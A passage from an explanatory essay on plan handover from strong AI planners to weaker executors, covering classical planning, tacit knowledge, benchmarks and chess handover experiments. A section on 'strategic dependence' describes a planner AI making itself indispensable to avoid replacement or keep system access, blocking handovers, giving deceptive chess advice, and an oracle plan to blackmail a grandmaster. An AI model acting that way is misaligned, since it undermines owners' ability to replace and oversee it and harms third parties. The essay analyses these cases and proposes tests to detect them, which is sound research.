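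A fact is therefore a hidden dependency if a step or the goal needs it to be true at some point and the written plan doesn't include that requirement. An executor that doesn't know about the link has no reason to see the restarted job as a threat.

### Triangle tables

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) described a way to hand over the links between a plan's steps along with the steps themselves. They worked at the Stanford Research Institute on a robot that pushed boxes from room to room. The STRIPS program wrote the robot's plans, and the PLANEX program supervised their execution.

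STRIPS stored each plan as a triangle table. Each step has a column that starts with the facts the step makes true. Lower rows keep only the facts that later steps leave intact. The leftmost column holds the facts the plan needs from the starting situation. STRIPS marked each fact it used to prove a step's preconditions.

From this table, PLANEX can work out what must be true now for a given step and all the steps after it to succeed. Fikes and colleagues call this set of facts a kernel. It contains everything that the remaining steps need and won't supply themselves. These are the kernels for a simplified version of the shop's plan, without the backup and the row count:

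| To continue from | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| Step 7, delete the old database | Jobs off, all records copied, dates converted, shop using the new database |
| Step 6, switch the shop over | Jobs off, all records copied, dates converted |
| Step 4, convert the dates | Jobs off, all records copied |
| Step 3, copy the database | Jobs off |
| Step 1, pause the jobs | Both servers running |

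Before each action, PLANEX searches backwards from the end of the plan until it finds a kernel whose facts all hold. It carries out that kernel's step, then searches again. If the goal already holds, it stops, and if no kernel holds, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan. This lets it skip steps that have become unnecessary and repeat steps that failed. In one example from Fikes and colleagues, the robot is supposed to push a box under a window, finds another box already there and continues with that one.

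Suppose PLANEX were running the shop's move and checked the kernels after the reboot, just before step 6. The kernels for steps 7, 6, 4 and 3 would fail because the jobs are running. The kernel for step 1 would hold, so PLANEX would pause the jobs again and repeat the copy.

To do this, STRIPS needs a formal description of what every action requires and changes, and it has to keep its proofs. PLANEX needs an accurate, current description of the world in the same logical language, or it can't test the facts. A plan in ordinary prose usually gives the steps in order without the reasons for them. An executor that reads "pause scheduled jobs" can't tell whether the pause matters for the backup, the copy or the whole move. A language model may guess the reason correctly, but it has no proof that the guess is right.

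In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues (2026) apply classical planning to language models. A conventional planning program decides which bookings a trip needs, and a language-model agent makes each one. The agent receives causal links from the plan along with its booking request. Daneshi and colleagues consider it an open question how much to tell an agent. The options range from the links that involve its own action to the planner's complete model.

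### Facts the planner leaves out

A plan can have a hidden dependency because the planner left out a fact it had, relied on a skill the executor lacks, or made an assumption it did not identify. Omitted facts are the easiest to supply because the planner already has them, but it still has to select which ones to pass on.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explaining a plan as bringing the planner's and the listener's models of the task closer together. Its example is Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Fetch's plan is to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. To someone who doesn't know about the danger, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step. Adding the fact that moving requires a tucked arm to the listener's model is enough to justify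 it.

In their notation, C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the best plan in that model. The planner's plan is the best one in its own model R, so

C(π, R) = C\*(R)

An explanation is a set of corrections, all taken from R, that turn the listener's model into a new model N. The explanation is complete if

C(π, N) = C\*(N)

which means that the listener can no longer find a better plan. Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest complete explanation, because a long one is harder to take in. When they removed ten facts from a listener's model of a block-stacking task, restoring two or three was enough. In a delivery task with five missing facts, the listener needed four or all five. Finding the smallest set can be slow. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three facts missing and almost two hours with ten.

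However, an explanation that convinces a listener may not be enough for an executor. Tucking Fetch's arm also lowers its torso, which has to stay low while the robot moves. The one-fact explanation leaves this out, so someone who had accepted the plan might raise the torso again after the arm was tucked, and the robot could fall. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation, which stays complete whatever else the listener learns. For Fetch, it consists of two facts: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso. But it omits the fact that the arm must be tucked, because the need to lower the torso already justifies the step. An executor needs to know every condition the plan depends on that it could break, including those that aren't needed to justify the plan.

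The method also assumes that the planner knows the listener's model and that the listener plans as well as the planner does. The second assumption fails when the executor is weaker than the planner. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first unrealistic for robots that assist people, and uses a language model to infer from the user's question what the user has misunderstood. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanations that work for several possible user models at once. Inferring misunderstandings from questions helps only if the executor notices that something is unclear and asks.

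### Skills the planner takes for granted

Some of what an executor needs to know is hard to put into a plan. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". He could ride a bicycle, but that did not mean he could explain how he kept his balance. Philosophers and sociologists call this kind of knowledge tacit.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how tacit knowledge spreads between laboratories by following scientists who were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. But Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* that everyone who tried to build the laser from written articles alone failed.

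The laser would not work if the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode was too long, because the wire's inductance (its resistance to changes in current) was then too high. A circuit diagram shows that the two parts are connected but not how far apart they should be. People working from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Those who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

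The knowledge could have been put into words, since "Keep this wire short" would have been enough. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, gives several reasons such things go unsaid. Experts may not realise that a newcomer needs to be told something, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask. Experts may also do something important by habit without knowing it matters. And some things that are easy to show are hard to describe.

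His main case is the measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported quality factors (a measure of how slowly the vibration dies away) of up to 400 million, while laboratories elsewhere got no higher than about 50 million. A group in Glasgow passed 100 million in 1999, after a week's work with a visiting member of the Moscow team. One of the Glasgow scientists then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The skill had spread through personal contact, and even that had taken several visits.

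A planner that hands over a page of text can't offer anything like those visits, but it can include worked examples. In *ASPERA*, Coca, Gaynor and colleagues (2025) had models write programs for an office assistant that books rooms and rearranges meetings. Given the full documentation, OpenAI's o1 (2024) completed 72.8% of tasks with one example and 80.1% with five. The extra examples must have supplied something the documentation did not, although it may have been little more than the expected style of program.

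Collins also notes that a difficult procedure becomes routine once someone packages it so that others can use it without the original skill. In the shop's case, the planner could write and test a program that converts the dates, instead of describing the conversion in step 4. The executor would then only have to run the program.

### Assumptions the planner hasn't noticed

The shop's plan has another gap. It pauses the scheduled jobs but leaves the shop open until step 6, so any order a customer places after the copy goes only into the old database. A planner that treated the jobs as the only source of new records would have had no reason to mention customer orders.

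Research on planning with incomplete domain models offers a partial answer. A domain model is the planner's description of the available actions and their effects. The planner marks any uncertain precondition or effect as possible. Each combination of these possibilities gives one complete model, and the plan's robustness is the share of those models in which the plan works.

Suppose the shop's planner has three doubts:

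- A paused job might restart before step 7.
- Customers might place orders during the move.
- Another program, such as the accounts software, might still read the old database after the switch.

Three yes-or-no doubts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible models. The plan as written works only if the answer to all three is no, so its robustness is 1 in 8. If the owner closes the shop during the move, the doubt about customers no longer matters and robustness rises to 2 in 8. Also disabling the jobs so that a reboot can't restart them raises it to 4 in 8. These figures treat the models as equally likely, though a planner with better information could weight them.

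The score covers only doubts the planner has listed. If the accounts software isn't on that list, the plan will score 4 in 4 for robustness after the two repairs and still break the accounts.

In Daneshi and colleagues' travel-booking example, such gaps appear during execution. The planning program works from a simplified description of the trip, while the agents see actual flights, hotels and prices. An agent may complete a booking that conflicts with what the rest of the plan requires. A monitoring program checks for conflicts after every booking, and if it finds one, it updates the planner's description and runs the planner again. Daneshi and colleagues also suggest letting agents propose additions to the planner's model, since they may find facts that it lacks, but this only works if the planner is still available.

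### Do agents ask or guess?

An executor that notices a gap in the plan can ask about it, state an assumption and continue, or guess without comment. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses much the same categories to classify research agents that receive vague questions. Stating an assumption at least gives the planner or the user a chance to correct it.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when instructions have gaps. Each of its 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs, has seven versions. One is complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules about what the agent may do are either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context, for a total of 20,160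 runs.

| Instructions | Task completed | Rules kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When instructions omit a goal, the work is usually left visibly unfinished. Omitting rules is more dangerous because checking only whether the work is done won't reveal the problem. Without the rules, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every run they finished.

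The zero is not a forecast for ordinary work, because Huang and colleagues deliberately gave the agents tools that reached protected data or went beyond the task. They also judged every run by the full set of rules, including those the agents had never received. The agents were not disobeying, just as the shop's executor would not be if it never received the owner's instruction to leave the order history alone.

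The agents seldom asked questions. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked one in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered during the test, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of an answer by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. When the goal was missing, this raised the share of runs that finished the task and kept the rules from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the rules were missing, the share rose from zero to only 3.2%, which suggests that the agents had asked in only about one run in 25. An agent can tell that something is missing when it has no goal, but it has little reason to suspect that an unstated rule exists.

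A more capable executor may not help either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best of the five models with complete instructions. When the instructions had gaps, they came fourth and fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models tested, came first. Giving the models credit for their questions did not change the order.

Training can improve when models ask for clarification and what they ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to be useful. They rewarded questions by how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer, and separately rewarded asking only when the query was ambiguous. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly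 judged whether to ask 84% of the time. Hidden dependencies are probably harder to spot than the gaps in these tests, because a plan can look complete even when it lacks a condition.

### Why not write longer plans?

If plans fail because of what they leave out, the planner could include more. The office-assistant experiment gives this idea some support, because it shows that leaving an executor to find relevant information for itself can be worse than giving it too much. With one example and the documentation for the entire library, about 2,400 words, o1 completed 72.8% of tasks. When it first had to pick out the functions it needed from a somewhat larger library, again with one example, it completed 28.4%. Coca and colleagues report that it missed about a third of the functions the tasks required.

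More information has drawbacks, though. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions before starting on a programming task. It matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The paper's explanation is that further questions also bring irrelevant or unusable material into the context, which offsets the useful information they add. This is only indirect evidence about plans, since the study varied the questions and not the length of a plan.

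Added detail can also be wrong, and St Sauver's arithmetic tests showed that a mistaken plan can be worse than none. Small errors add up for planners as they do for executors, so a plan with more statements is more likely to contain a false one.

Some knowledge is also hard to write out in full. Collins uses the example of the letter x in algebra. It means the same in chalk as in ink, but may mean something different in italics, and its value can change from one equation to the next. As the list of such rules grows, it becomes more confusing and starts to resemble a list of every past use of x, which is no guide to the next one. A longer plan also won't include assumptions that the planner hasn't noticed.

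If a planner does add to a plan, conditions are likely to be more useful than extra steps. The shop's planner could write: "Close the shop before step 3. Until step 7 is finished, nothing may write to the old database. Before deleting it, check its log for changes since the copy, and stop if you find any." This gives the executor part of what a kernel gave PLANEX. It covers restarted jobs, late orders and sources of new records that the planner never thought of, because the executor checks whether the database has changed and doesn't have to foresee what might change it. It would not protect the accounts software, which only reads the old database and so leaves no changes in the log. To protect that software, somebody has to ask who else uses the database before the executor deletes it.

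## Why some plans can only be finished by their author

A plan that states every condition can still fail if the remaining steps are too hard for the executor. If the shop's owner wants to keep selling during the move, the planner might run the old and new databases side by side for two days, with a small program copying each change from one to the other. The plan tells the executor that whenever the databases disagree about an order, it must work out which version is right before the warehouse ships it. This requires reading payment records, stock levels and emails to infer what happened, several times an hour. The planner can do this reliably, but the executor often gets it wrong, even though it knows exactly what it is supposed to do.

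### Two values of the same state

An author-dependent plan succeeds if the planner completes it and fails, or does harm, if the executor does. To measure this, take the state of the task at one moment and call it s. It includes the work already done and the steps that remain. Let P(s) be the chance of success if the planner continues from there, and E(s) the chance if the executor does. The difference

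D(s) = P(s) − E(s)

is the author-dependence of that state. Since both chances start from the same half-finished work, the difference comes only from who carries on.

Part of the difference may be due to hidden dependencies. An evaluator can estimate how much by giving the executor every relevant fact the planner has and measuring E(s) again. If the gap closes, the plan had omitted facts the executor needed. Any gap that remains comes from skill. The short wire in Collins's laser was a hidden dependency, because one sentence could have conveyed it. Riding a bicycle is closer to author-dependence, since even a perfect account of how to balance wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

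### A bold plan and a modest one

Call the side-by-side move the bold plan. The modest plan is to close the shop on Sunday night, copy everything and reopen on Monday. It is simpler, but the work may not be finished by morning. Suppose these are the chances of success:

| | Planner finishes | Executor finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 90% | 30% |
| Modest plan | 75% | 65% |

A planner that expects to finish the job itself should choose the bold plan. But it might hit a spending limit or an outage, or the owner might switch to a cheaper model partway through. If h is the chance that the executor has to take over, the overall chances of success are

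Bold: 0.90 × (1 − h) + 0.30 × h = 0.90 − 0.60h

Modest: 0.75 × (1 − h) + 0.65 × h = 0.75 − 0.10h

The two are equal when 0.15 = 0.50h, which gives h = 0.30. Above a 30% chance of handover, the modest plan is better.

| Chance of handover | Bold plan succeeds | Modest plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 84% | 74% |
| 30% | 72% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 100% | 30% | 65% |

Even a small chance of a handover on each turn can add up to 30%. If the planner needs 20 more turns and each has a 2% chance of being its last, the chance of a handover is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. (This assumes the executor's chances of success are the same whenever it takes over.) With opusplan the handover is certain, so only the bottom row matters, and the planner's own 90% is irrelevant.

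The calculation treats all failures alike, which makes the bold plan look better than it is. A failed modest plan leaves the shop on its old server, but by the time the bold plan fails, the warehouse may already have shipped the wrong orders. To account for this, we can count a success as 1, a harmless failure as 0 and a harmful one as −1, and assume that all of the bold plan's failures are harmful and none of the modest plan's are. The bold plan is then worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 if the planner finishes it and 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 if the executor does, while the modest plan's values don't change. With a handover chance of h, the plans are equally good when 0.80 − 1.20h = 0.75 − 0.10h, or h is about 0.045, so the modest plan is already better at a handover chance of 5%.

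A plan can have a small D(s) and still be bad. A plan that succeeds 20% of the time whoever finishes it has no author-dependence, but it is worse than either of these. Someone who knows that a handover is coming should compare plans by E(s). D(s) is more useful as a warning that the planner's own success rate is a poor guide to the executor's.

### Asking an oracle to beat a grandmaster

The shop could avoid the problem by choosing the modest plan. Some people argue that certain tasks offer no such choice, because no written plan can make up for the executor's lack of skill. The argument comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a partly fictionalised conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth about asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure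 cancer. Wentworth argues that most plans that could achieve something so hard involve acquiring power and resources, usually in ways that people would object to. In his view, much of the danger is therefore in the search for a plan that works, even if the oracle never acts.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, replied with a separate argument about the size of such a plan. It runs roughly as follows:

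1. A hard task in the real world produces observations that the planner can't predict.
2. A plan written in advance needs a branch for every observation that would change what to do next, and the branches multiply with each step.
3. Each branch takes thought as well as space. A surprising experiment may force a scientist to rethink the whole problem, so the planner would have to do that rethinking for every result that might occur.
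4. A reasoner, meaning a system that can think during the task, only has to think about the results that do occur. "Do some science and digest the actual results" is a short plan, but only for something that can do science.
5. An oracle asked for a complete plan can therefore do one of four things. It can find no plan, run out of memory or time, give a plan that includes running a reasoner, or ask for each new observation and reply with a single action.

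Soares uses chess as his example. The oracle can't write out the moves to play at the start of a game, because it would need an answer to everything the opponent might do. Even if the opponent had only two sensible replies to each move, a 30-move game could go 2^30 ways, or over a billion. With three replies, there would be about 206 trillion. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so a catalogue of positions would be shorter than a catalogue of games, but still far too long for a person to use.

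The first two outcomes in Soares's list give the user nothing. In the third, the user has to trust the reasoner, and in the fourth, the oracle. Soares concludes that limiting an AI to writing plans doesn't remove the need to make some system trustworthy. The argument is just as much a problem for someone who hopes to use a weaker executor, because the executor must either be a capable reasoner itself or merely carry out decisions the oracle has made.

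Asking for one move at a time still has some value, because the player can refuse a move, stop asking or consult a second oracle. But Soares expects the moves to be hard to understand, and a player who can't tell why a move is good has little basis for refusing it.

### How many tasks branch like chess

The second premise is true of many tasks, but their plans don't have to be long. For example, suppose one person picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 and another has to find it, hearing only "higher" or "lower" after each guess. A plan that listed what to do after every sequence of answers would need around a million entries. The rule "guess the middle of the remaining range" replaces all of them, finds the number within 20 guesses, and is easy for a weak executor to follow.

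Chess has such rules too. A beginner can learn a short procedure for checkmating a lone king with a king and rook, and it works against any defence. Whether a weaker executor can finish a plan depends on the length of the shortest adequate rule and how much skill it takes to apply.

dxu, in *dxu's shortform*, makes a related point about when goal-directed reasoning becomes necessary. As the shortest route to a result gets longer, the possible paths multiply, and it becomes hard to describe the good ones except by where they lead. A reasoner turns a description of the result into a choice of actions. It is needed in the cases where simple rules about the path can't do that job.

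Soares doubted that every hard task is like chess. In his original comment, he allowed that people might cure cancer through an enormous amount of fast trial and error, without a reasoner in the plan. Later in the discussion, he agreed that a chess plan might be compressed without a full reasoner and that he had been oversimplifying. A plan can be much more complex than a one-line rule without containing a reasoner. For example, researchers have trained neural networks on billions of chess moves scored by an engine, and these networks can play well from the current board position without searching ahead. The networks are a compressed form of the tree, but nobody could do their calculations by hand.

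Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, questioned Wentworth's argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, from beating a grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. He was asking which goals would require a dangerous agent, but the tasks also differ in how they branch. One goal was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Finding a proof may take a lot of trial and error, but the finished proof has no branches, and a less capable reader or a proof checker can go through it line by line. Another was founding a billion-dollar company, a task in which customers and competitors react to every step.

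A commenter replying to Ngo guessed that whether an AI can do a task safely depends mostly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Isolation should also reduce branching, because fewer outside events can interfere, but it isn't enough on its own. Chess is about as isolated as a task can be, yet it still branches because the opponent chooses half of the moves.

Most of the shop's plan has few branches. A row count either matches or it doesn't, and a short list of instructions covers both cases. The ambiguous dates in step 4 could appear in thousands of combinations, but one rule handles them all: "If a date could be read in two ways, keep the original text and add the record to a list for the owner." The planner gives up some completeness for a rule that a weak executor can follow. A chess player can't set a hard position aside like this, because the clock keeps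 running and every position needs a move. The bold plan is closer to chess, since customers keep ordering while the executor tries to work out which record is right.

### Could an oracle write a chess book?

If rules can replace the tree, an oracle might be able to write a book of them that makes a weak player strong. Several commenters on Raemon's post discussed whether such a book could help someone beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion.

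One commenter thought that instructions of readable length might beat a particular expert at least once, by exploiting habits nobody had yet noticed. A casual player disagreed. Chess depends on working through possible moves, which people do slowly, and on judging the resulting positions. That judgment probably can't be written as a procedure a person could carry out in time, so a beginner following such instructions might spend hours on one move. The casual player thought the oracle's best hope would be a list of trick openings, and that these would seldom work.

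A more optimistic commenter pointed out that some principles apply across many positions, such as capturing towards the centre, or placing knights and bishops where they have many moves. They didn't expect a day's worth of such rules to let a beginner beat a player rated 1200, a modest amateur level. But nobody knew how good the best possible book could be. People have worked much harder at playing chess well than at explaining it simply. An oracle might invent a hundred new concepts as useful as "development" or "pressure", and explain them so clearly that readers easily remember them. A beginner could then spot mistakes in the play of someone much more experienced.

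A sceptic replied that Carlsen would easily beat a beginner who had read even a perfect chess book, because he would still calculate faster and further. Principles sometimes conflict, and a reader needs practice to know which one to follow. Beginners also overlook moves, and a rule about capturing towards the centre doesn't help someone who hasn't seen the capture. The sceptic added that players often get worse just after reading a chess book, until practice turns the advice into habit.

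These objections are about the executor's skill, so a longer book wouldn't answer them. Another commenter mentioned machine teaching, which studies how to choose the best examples for a given learner, and called some of its results dramatic, though perhaps of little practical use. The sceptic conceded that this was a sign that much better teaching material might exist.

*Teaching Teachers How to Teach* (2025) describes a paper from late 2023 on using a superhuman chess engine to teach professional players new concepts, and reports that the method worked very well and that one of the players later became world champion. This supports the optimist's claim that an engine can contain ideas that people haven't found but can learn, though not the stronger claim about beginners, because professionals already have the calculation skills and practice needed to use a new idea. A player strong enough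 to take part in such a study might also have won the title without it.

The sceptic and the optimist also considered a book of memorised moves, which would need no judgement from the reader. If the oracle could predict Carlsen perfectly, a single half-page list of moves would beat him. The opponent's unpredictability, more than the difficulty of the moves, therefore rules out a fixed plan. The sceptic thought Carlsen's moves would depend on his mood and on games he had played since the oracle wrote the book.

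The next best thing is a line in which the opponent's replies are nearly forced. The sceptic estimated that a beginner might memorise 1,000 moves, and that a line would have to last about 30 moves to win a typical game. Even if each move in a 40-move line is 98% predictable, the whole line comes up only 45% of the time. In a real opening that the sceptic looked up, Black's first six replies were played 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85% of the time. Together, these replies would come up in only 20% of games, so the memorised line would already be useless in the other 80%. At the same rate, a 30-move line would come up about once in 2,800 games. The figures are rough, because some come from Carlsen's games and others from everybody's, and the sceptic picked the opening by a quick search. An oracle could certainly find better lines, but they would have to be both forced and winning, from positions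 that engines and grandmasters consider roughly equal.

The chess-oracle argument still holds for a beginner playing Carlsen, but it is much weaker when the executor is only slightly less skilled than the planner. The planner also seems to need to fit the plan to its executor, since, as the sceptic observed, the ideal book for a beginner is different from the ideal book for a player rated 1200.

### Innocent and strategic dependence

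A planner may choose an author-dependent plan because it misjudges who will finish it. It estimates each plan's chance of success as if it would carry out the steps itself, then chooses the bold plan at 90% over the alternative at 75%. This is innocent dependence, because the planner has nothing to gain from the executor's failure and would have chosen differently if it had used the executor's chance of success.

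Strategic dependence arises when the planner benefits from still being needed. Its goal might be to avoid being replaced or to keep its access to the shop's systems. Given two plans that it could finish equally well, it would choose the one that the executor couldn't finish.

A planner could also have a strategic reason to stay without caring about its own survival. In the example, a handover lowers the bold plan's chance of success by 60 percentage points and the modest plan's by 10. Once the bold plan is under way, a planner that wants only to complete the move has six times as much reason to prevent a handover as it would under the modest plan, even if it didn't choose the bold plan for strategic reasons. Preventing a handover is then a small instance of what Wentworth and Raemon call a convergent instrumental goal. Such a goal is useful for almost any purpose, so a capable system may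 pursue it whatever its final aim is.

The evidence for innocent dependence is indirect. The drop that Dong and colleagues measured when a weaker model carried out a strong planner's plans can be read as P − E at the start of a plan. That gives an author-dependence of about 24 points for the Gemini pair, and little or none for the DeepSeek and GPT pairs. But these figures don't show whether the Gemini planner could have chosen an easier plan that suited its executor better, because the tasks may have been hard for the weaker model under any plan. The next section describes experiments that come closer to measuring this, in which one chess engine or language model takes over another's unfinished work.

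The closest work on strategic dependence is a proposal. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) suggest training some chess advisers to help the player win and others to make the player lose by giving deceptively bad advice. The player wouldn't know which kind was advising. Both kinds would be far better at chess than the player, so the experience might help people prepare to deal with AI systems more intelligent than themselves.

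The deceptive adviser in this design aims to make the player lose rather than to make itself needed, but a plan that only its author can finish would still give it a good way to cheat. It could recommend a line that is sound for a grandmaster but hopeless for the player. A chess engine would rate every move as good, because it evaluates positions assuming strong play will follow. To catch the adviser, someone would have to estimate how well this particular player could continue, which is E(s).

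The shop's owner likewise can't tell from the bold plan alone whether the planner overestimated the executor or wanted to be called back. Comparing plans written under different conditions would help. For example, the owner could tell the planner how skilled the executor is and that the executor will finish the work. An innocent planner that understands this should switch to the modest plan. A planner that keeps the bold plan may be strategic, or it may just be bad at predicting what a weaker model can do.

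An experiment could separate those two explanations by keeping the executor the same and changing which model helps when it gets stuck. The executor would call back the planner in one version and a different model of equal ability in the other. A planner that aims only for a good result has little reason to write different plans in the two versions. If its plans are harder to finish only when it would be called back, that would suggest a strategic motive. The test is imperfect because the planner may recognise it as a test, or may reasonably expect to understand its own half-finished work better than another model would.

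The obvious remedy for innocent dependence is to have the planner choose the plan that the executor is most likely to complete, but the planner needs limits on what the plan may do as well as an accurate estimate of who will finish it. One commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* described an oracle that is asked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. Because the player might make a mistake, the oracle advises asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that somebody knows about an affair he had there, and he loses on purpose. Any beginner could carry out this plan, so its author-dependence is close to zero, but it is blackmail. If the planner might be strategic, its own estimate isn't enough, and the owner would have to measure E(s) by letting the executor try the plan on a copy of the database.

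## Experiments on taking over another agent's unfinished work

An experimenter can test whether an executor can finish a half-done job by interrupting the planner, putting the executor in its place and counting how often the executor succeeds. Researchers did this first with chess engines and later with language models.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) began from a familiar complaint among chess players that they copy an engine's recommended move and then can't follow it up. They wanted an engine that leaves positions a much weaker player can take over at any moment, without giving up too much of its own strength. Such positions have a high E(s), the executor's chance of success from a given state.

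### Two chess games with a weak partner

The strong engine, Leela, is an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero and played at an Elo rating of about 3050, well above the best humans. The weak engine, Maia, is a neural network that imitates human players at a chosen skill level. Most tests used Maia 1100, which plays like someone around the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess.

In two chess variants, each side had one strong and one weak engine. In the first, a coin toss before every move decided which partner would play it, and the partners could not consult. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chose which knight to move and where.

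Hamade and colleagues built three replacements for Leela as the strong partner:

- The tree agent adds a search to Maia. It looks ahead through the moves Maia would consider and values positions as Maia would, so it needs no strong engine at all.
- The expector simulates the other players. In the coin game it works through the four possible results of the next two tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
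- The attuned agent is Leela with extra training on games in which Leela and Maia played as partners.

Each replacement, paired with Maia, played against a team of Leela and Maia. A draw counts as half a win, so a score of 50% means the two sides were equal.

| Strong partner | Coin game | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
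| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

(The last column gives the versions built for the coin game. The attuned agent built for hand and brain scored 4.5%.)

All three agents were better partners than Leela, though much weaker at ordinary chess. The tree agent scored almost no points against Leela in ordinary chess, but it won both team games. The bottom row rules out the explanation that a weak player does better with an equally weak partner.

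### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To see where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move lowered the mover's chance of winning, in percentage points. In the expector's coin games, the expector played slightly worse than Leela, losing 1.37 points per move compared with 1.16, a difference of 0.21. But the expector's weak partner, Maia, lost 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's Maia.

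That advantage had two immediate sources. The expector and the tree agent both left their own Maia easier positions and tricked the opposing Maia into mistakes. The attuned agent tricked the opposing Maia a little but gave its own no measurable immediate help. The tree and attuned agents also had a slower effect, because their earlier choices led to positions in which their own Maia made smaller errors than the opposing one.

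In the coin game, an expector that only set traps for its opponent scored 62.5%, while one that only helped its partner scored 57.0%. A shop moving its database has no opponent to trick, so the 57.0% is the better guide to what a planner might gain by making its work easier to continue. In hand and brain, the expector was the only strong partner that got better moves out of Maia than Maia would have chosen unaided, and only by 0.3 points. The tree agent had the highest score in that game but made its partner's moves slightly worse, and it seems to have won by provoking larger errors from the other side.

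The engines' performance also depended on whether they were built for their partner. When engines built for Maia 1100 were paired with the stronger Maia 1900 in the coin game, the tree agent's score fell from 56.5% to 41.5%, and the expector's fell from 66.5% to 53.0%. Engines built for Maia 1900 still scored above 50% with the weaker Maia. Hamade and colleagues suspect that engines built for a very weak player take risks that rely on mistakes a better player doesn't make.

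The partner's playing style also mattered. With another engine, Stockfish, weakened to about the strength of Maia 1100, the expector and the attuned agent both scored 44.0%. The expector did better with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, using the generic Maia of the nearest rating as its model of each. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of them. A developer who swaps one cheap executor for another of equal skill therefore can't assume that the planner's work will suit the new one.

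Maia inherits the board but no explanation of what the strong engine planned to do next, so these games test only how easy the half-finished work is to continue. They provide little evidence about how well a plan has been explained. The strong partner also returns for about half the moves in the coin game, so it can repair some of the damage, which it couldn't do after a single handover.

### Continuing a stronger model's reasoning

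With language models, the second agent can continue from the first one's reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether open models could use the start of a stronger model's correct reasoning, an ability they call guidability. They tested each model on mathematics problems it had solved at most once in eight attempts. They put the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a correct solution at the start of the model's own thinking and let it continue.

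The study covers 15 models, but this test used only ten, because the best five solved so many of the problems that too few hard ones remained. On the problems that all ten found too hard, the models' average scores ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%. The best of the ten, R1-Qwen-32B, solved 4.1% when it had a fifth of the solution and only 14.2% when it had four-fifths.

A control test supports the explanation that the remaining steps were too hard for the models, rather than that unfamiliar text confused them. When a model continued a stronger model's opening on problems it could always solve alone, it still succeeded at least 98% of the time. The stronger model had finished all of the hard solutions, so the author-dependence here seems to come from skill. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because Li and Goyal used only solutions that had turned out right. To measure the stronger model's chance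 of success fairly, they would have had to restart it at each cut-off point as well.

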